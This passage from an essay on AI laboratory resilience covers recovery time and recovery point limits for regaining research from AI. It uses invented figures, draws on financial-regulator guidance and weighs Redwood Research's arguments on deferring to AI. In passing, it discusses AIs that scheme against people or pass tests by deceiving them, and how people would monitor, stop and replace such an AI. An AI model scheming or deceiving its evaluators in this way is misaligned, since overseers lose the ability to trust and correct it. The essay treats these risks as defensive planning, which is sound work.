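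## Choosing limits, and whether human recovery is the right target

Once a laboratory has estimated its recovery time, even as a wide range, it has to decide whether that time is short enough. That depends on how much harm builds up while the research is stopped, so different research lines need different limits.

### Limits for three research lines

Suppose a laboratory has one team that monitors a model the public already uses, another that runs safety tests on a model before its release, and a third that works on long-term theory. By asking what would happen if each team stopped work or lost some of its past results, managers might arrive at these limits (all invented):

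| Research line | Harm from a delay | Tolerable delay | Harm from a setback | Tolerable setback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a public model | Dangerous uses go unnoticed | 6 hours | Attackers whom the AI wrongly cleared stay active | 1 week |
| Safety tests before a release | The release is late, or goes ahead untested | 20 working days | The team has to repeat finished tests | 5 working days |
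| Long-term theory | Progress slows and other teams wait | 125 working days | The team has to redo proofs and plans | 25 working days |

The monitoring team's AI catches about 40 seriously dangerous uses of the public model a day. Managers have decided they could tolerate at most ten going unnoticed, which gives them six hours to restore monitoring. That is far too short for people to learn the work, but the laboratory can gain time by restricting the model. If traffic were cut to a tenth of its usual level and dangerous uses fell in proportion, ten would take 60 hours to build up.

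The theory team has no deadline, so the first few weeks of delay do little harm. After six months, though, some members may have left and other teams may have stopped waiting for results. A setback is more serious because unaided people take so long to redo the work. At the worked example's minimum acceptable level of 0.20 units a day, they need five days to redo each day of AI-assisted work. If managers would accept 125 working days of redoing, the team can lose at most 25 days of AI-assisted work. If faults usually take 15 days to be noticed, that leaves ten, so people have to check the work independently every ten days.

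### Postponing a release

The tolerable delay for the safety tests depends on a date that the laboratory sets itself. Suppose the release is 60 working days away and the tests would take eight days with AI. Unaided people producing 0.20 units a day would need 40. Tests that they run before reaching the minimum acceptable level do not count, because a badly run safety test can be worse than none. The tolerable delay is then:

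days until release − (test work left ÷ unaided output per day) = 60 − (8 ÷ 0.20) = 20 working days

The team in the worked example takes 50 days to recover, so it would finish the tests 30 days after the planned release. Postponing the release by 30 days raises the tolerable delay to 50 days. Postponing it by 40 days leaves a ten-day margin, which helps because the recovery time objective has to fit inside the tolerable period.

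A laboratory can postpone a model's release, whereas a bank can't postpone the end of the month, so the laboratory's limit is easier to adjust but also easier to abuse. Managers could record a long tolerable delay on the assumption that they would postpone the release, then release the model untested when the AI failed. A rule made in advance that the model can't be released until the tests are complete would make the longer limit believable. Even then, postponing a public release doesn't protect a laboratory whose staff are already using the model.

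The laboratory also has to plan for a disruption at the worst moment. For a loss of access, that is just before testing begins, because each day of testing with AI uses one day of the schedule but saves people five days of work, so the tolerable delay grows by four days. For a loss of trust, the worst moment is the day before the release, when every finished test comes into doubt. Recovering and then repeating all the tests would take 90 working days. If managers would accept only 25 days of repeated tests, the team can lose at most five days of AI testing, so people have to check the tests at least once every five days of testing.

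### Resuming quickly on unchecked work

The recovery time and recovery point limits can conflict. A team that has lost trust in its AI will resume sooner if it builds on the doubted work without checking it first.

Suppose all of a team's next work depends on one result, which has a one-in-three chance of being wrong and would take the whole team 18 days to check. If the team checks first, it can spend days 19 to 36 on new work that rests on a sound result. If half the team checks while the other half starts the new work, the check takes 36 days. By then the team has done the same amount of new work, but it has a one-in-three chance of losing all of it, which is an average loss of six days' work by the whole team. Starting at once is therefore better only if waiting 18 days would do more harm than that loss.

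Financial regulators have faced this conflict for years. CPMI-IOSCO's *Guidance on cyber resilience for financial market infrastructures* (2016) covers the systems that settle and record payments and trades, whose failure could spread through the financial system. (CPMI is a committee of the Bank for International Settlements, or BIS, and IOSCO is the international organization of securities regulators.) The guidance says operators should design and test their systems to safely resume critical operations within two hours of a disruption, even in extreme but plausible scenarios, and to complete settlement by the end of the day.

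The guidance cautions that even operators with this capability should "exercise judgment in effecting resumption" so that they do not increase the risks to themselves or to the institutions connected to them. Operators must therefore be able to restart within two hours, but they are not required to do so in all circumstances. The same sentence also states that finishing settlement by the end of the day is crucial, so operators are still under pressure to restart.

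Despite this caution, industry sources told Risk.net that some of the expectations would be difficult and even dangerous to meet, and that resuming quickly after an attack could be counterproductive (*Experts question CPMI-Iosco cyber guidance*).

Ten years later, the regulators themselves made a similar point in CPMI-IOSCO's *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026), warning that an operator who simply restarts within two hours of an attack may restore the vulnerable state the attacker exploited. The toolkit is voluntary and leaves the 2016 guidance in place. BIS (2026) asked for comments on the toolkit by December 1.

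The toolkit describes two ways to recover corrupted data. In a "fix-backward" recovery, the operator returns to the last state known to be sound. In a "fix-forward" recovery, the operator continues from a state it does not fully trust and repairs the data as it goes. CPMI-IOSCO considers fixing forward viable only when the corruption is limited or going back is impractical.

The monitoring team would probably have to fix forward. It could keep using the doubted AI's list of suspicious accounts while checking it, because an imperfect list is better than none for a few days. The testing team should fix backward, since its job is to decide whether a model is safe to release. The theory team can usually fix backward too, because it has six months.

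Some preparation makes the conflict less severe. The 2016 guidance recommends that operators keep a copy of all the data they receive and process, and consider agreements to obtain uncorrupted data from other institutions. The toolkit adds an isolated copy of the system, where one group can look for the last sound state while another investigates the cause. A laboratory could store its raw data with a collaborator and keep fixed copies of each research line that no AI can alter. People could then start checking within hours, but the checks would take as long as before.

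The guidance also says the recovery point should be consistent with the time allowed for resumption. If a laboratory promises to restore monitoring in four hours but needs three weeks to find data it can trust, it has set limits that it can't meet together.

### The price of staying in practice

A laboratory can shorten its recovery by having people regularly do some of the research without AI. With a speed-up factor of 4, a team that reserves 20% of its time for unaided work produces 0.80 units a day in the rest of its time and 0.05 in the reserved time (20% of 0.25). Its total is 0.85 units a day, so the practice costs 15% of its output. In general, if r is the share of time reserved and s is the speed-up factor, the cost is:

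r × (1 − 1/s)

Reserving 20% of time for practice without AI reduces output by 10% if AI speeds up work by a factor of 2, and by 17.5% if the factor is 8. The loss can never exceed 20%. A laboratory that is very unsure of its speed-up factor can therefore still estimate the loss fairly well.

Measured by output alone, practice loses more than it gains. Suppose it keeps the team as well prepared as the one that repeated its recovery exercise, so that the team recovers in 28 working days instead of 50. Restarting 22 days sooner adds at most 5.5 units, which is what the team can produce in that time at its full unaided speed. Practice reduces output by 37.5 units over a working year of 250 days, so the team would need almost seven disruptions a year to make up the loss.

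Practice makes more sense as insurance against harm that output does not measure. In the release example, a team that recovered in 28 days would finish its safety tests eight days late instead of 30. Practice would also be worth more if, without it, people's skills would decline too far for them ever to reach the minimum acceptable level.

The laboratory does not have to take this precaution for every team. If it has ten research lines of equal size and only one has a limit that practice could help it meet, reserving 20% of that team's time reduces the laboratory's total output by 1.5%.

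Competition makes it hard for a laboratory to give up even a modest share of its output. If it gives up 15% and starts 20 working days ahead of an equally fast rival that gives up nothing, it loses its lead after about 133 working days. The laboratory bears the whole loss, but much of the benefit goes to the public, who are safer if the laboratory can stop a faulty AI without abandoning its monitoring. Teams inside the laboratory have a smaller version of the same problem, because a manager who sets aside time for practice will look less productive than one who does not, unless the laboratory allows for this when it compares them.

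Regulators could spread the burden of preparation by requiring it of everyone. *Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* suggests requiring AI providers to have a safe fallback, much as hospitals must have backup power. Its author had spent only about 15 hours on the idea and is not confident in it. The suggested fallback is a weaker, trustworthy AI, so the rule would not necessarily keep people in practice at working without AI. Laboratories in countries without the rule would still have an advantage.

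### The objection that people will be left behind

The most serious objection to planning for human recovery has three premises:

- AI-led research will move beyond what people can continue.
- A recovery target that people cannot meet is empty.
- A laboratory has only so much effort to spend on safety.

If all three are true, the laboratory should put its effort into making AI trustworthy instead of preparing people to take over.

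*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives reasons to expect that people will be left behind, although it is about handing work over to AI, not taking it back. The paper uses "full deference" to mean letting AIs do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. Redwood argues that avoiding such deference will become increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible.

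Redwood imagines projects with thousands to hundreds of thousands of AI copies, each working at perhaps 50 times human speed for months. People would probably have very little context on the work, and might take too long to understand some of it. Even if we ignore the number of copies, a 50-fold speed-up would limit unaided people to 2% of normal output. To reach 20%, the laboratory would need ten times as many people.

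Slowing safety research so that people can take it over could also make a laboratory less safe. If AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI while safety research stays at that slower pace, the safety results may come too late to be useful.

If people cannot take over, they have to rely on the AI being trustworthy. Most of Redwood Research's proposals address this, including testing how an AI behaves on work that people can still check and studying whether good behaviour carries over to work that they cannot. Redwood prefers to defer to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, partly because people would have a better chance of recovering if those AIs turned out to be scheming (secretly working against them), though it says this "isn't really a promising hope".

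Redwood does not think trust will come easily either. It expects deferring to AI in a hurry to pose huge risks and says buying more time would be much better. It also describes partial deference, in which people rely on AI for some tasks and still do others themselves. If a laboratory did this, people could resume only some of its research lines.

### What people would still have to do

A recovery target is still useful when people cannot meet it, and the assumption that it isn't is the weakest premise in the argument against human recovery targets. If a laboratory's staff can no longer reach 20% of normal output without AI, managers learn from the missed target that the research line now depends on AI. They may accept that dependence, but they should decide before the speed-up factor passes 5 and unaided output falls below 20%, rather than discover the dependence during a disruption.

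People may also not need to continue the research after losing an AI. They might only have to stop its work safely, keep essential monitoring going and evaluate a replacement. Each of these tasks can have its own recovery time objective, with a minimum acceptable level that does not depend on how fast the AI was.

To stop safely, people have to end any experiments in progress, withdraw the AI's permissions and preserve its data and logs. They can do this without understanding the research if they prepare the controls in advance and keep them separate from anything the AI wrote. Chemical plants similarly have independent systems that shut equipment down when a physical reading such as pressure goes too high. Stopping can also be dangerous. If the AI also defends the laboratory's computers against attack, for example, switching it off could leave them exposed.

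Monitoring is harder because of its volume. In August, Anthropic's monitors were analysing about 32 million decisions a day by its internal agents. If one person could judge 1,000 decisions a day (an invented figure, like those that follow), reading them all would take 32,000 people. If the laboratory switched off 99% of its agents and used ordinary software to pick out the riskiest tenth of the remaining decisions, 32 people would be enough. People can therefore keep up the monitoring only if they can also reduce the agents' activity.

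People judging a replacement AI need to recognize good research more than they need to produce it. They could give the AI problems whose answers they had established independently, and inspect its work. In some fields, people can check a result they could not reproduce, as the physicists who examined the Yang-Mills proof did.

The objection also remains mostly valid for this task. Redwood Research is most concerned with strategy and other open-ended work that people can't check well, and a replacement AI would be hardest to judge on that work. If the previous AI had passed the laboratory's tests by deceiving people, the laboratory would need new tests as well as a new AI. Redwood expects people to need at least a few months to work out how to make deference safe the first time. A laboratory that had to repeat the process after losing trust in its AI might also need months, so its recovery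 time objective for this task should allow for that.

People can also work to make AI trustworthy while preparing to lose it. Even a perfectly trustworthy AI can become unavailable because of an outage or a government order, as Fable 5 did for 19 days. Some work serves both purposes. When people independently check an AI's results, they learn whether it deserves trust and move the trusted point forward. An AI that accepts correction, as Redwood wants, is much more useful if someone still knows when to correct it.

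So the objection mostly holds against asking people to continue AI-led theory at a fifth of its normal speed, but not against asking them to stop the work, watch a model that remains in use, or decide what should replace the AI.

### Running for 72 hours without AI

A related AI safety proposal is that institutions such as chemical plants and hospitals should prove they can run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and at short notice. A plant would specify in advance which signs of trouble require operators to switch off the AI, and operators could act without waiting for AI specialists. They might have 30 minutes to stabilize their equipment by hand. The plant would also record how many errors people made and what share of staff had taken part in a drill.

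The proposal illustrates this with an imagined drill on a distillation column, in which operators expect to regain manual control within 15 to 30 minutes but find that it could take considerably longer. The scenario is plausible, though not based on a measurement, and it is a good reason to hold such a drill.

The test would suit the monitoring team, which works continuously and has a limit measured in hours. Seventy-two hours covers nine eight-hour shifts, so the team could not pass by having its best people work through one night.

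The laboratory would learn very little about the other two teams from a 72-hour test. In the worked example, managers spend the first three working days deciding whether to withdraw the AI, so the test could end before anyone had started reading the AI's work. A theory team could pass by doing nothing, because a three-day pause in its work would go unnoticed.

A version for research would give each task its own deadline. People might have four hours to stop the AI's experiments without losing data, two days to restore monitoring while the public model is restricted, and 15 working days to reach the standard needed for a safety test.

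Laboratories could also copy the proposal's rule for bringing an AI back. At first the AI only gives advice while people stay in charge and compare its suggestions with their own decisions. For a research team, that might mean a month in which the AI and the researchers separately plan each experiment. This would delay the return to full speed, but it would give people evidence of how well the AI does the work they want it to do.

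### How a stated number can mislead

Writing down a recovery time can make a laboratory feel safer without making it safer. In 2016, for example, CPMI-IOSCO gave operators of financial market infrastructures 12 months to develop concrete plans for meeting the two-hour recovery target. By February 2021, a small number of the 37 operators it assessed still had no plans designed to meet it, according to BIS's *CPMI and IOSCO report on financial market infrastructures' cyber resilience* (2022). Some others had plans that fell short in extreme attacks, or had not tested their defences and backups after major changes to their systems.

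These operators had regulators, a clear definition of success and several years to prepare. An AI laboratory would have none of those advantages when it set its first target, and its systems would change much faster than theirs.

A stated recovery time can also increase the dependence it is meant to limit. Managers who believe people could take over in 50 days may feel free to hand more work to AI, which makes the 50-day estimate out of date. Redwood Research expects that companies might deny they were fully deferring to AI, because it sounds frightening. A published recovery time would make that denial more convincing, even if no one had tested it.

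The laboratory can make the target harder to misuse by always reporting it with the latest test result. For example, a report might read "Target 20 working days; one team out of ten tested, in March; not recovered when the exercise ended on day 15." Managers could then see that they do not yet know whether people could take over in time, while "twenty working days" alone sounds reassuring.
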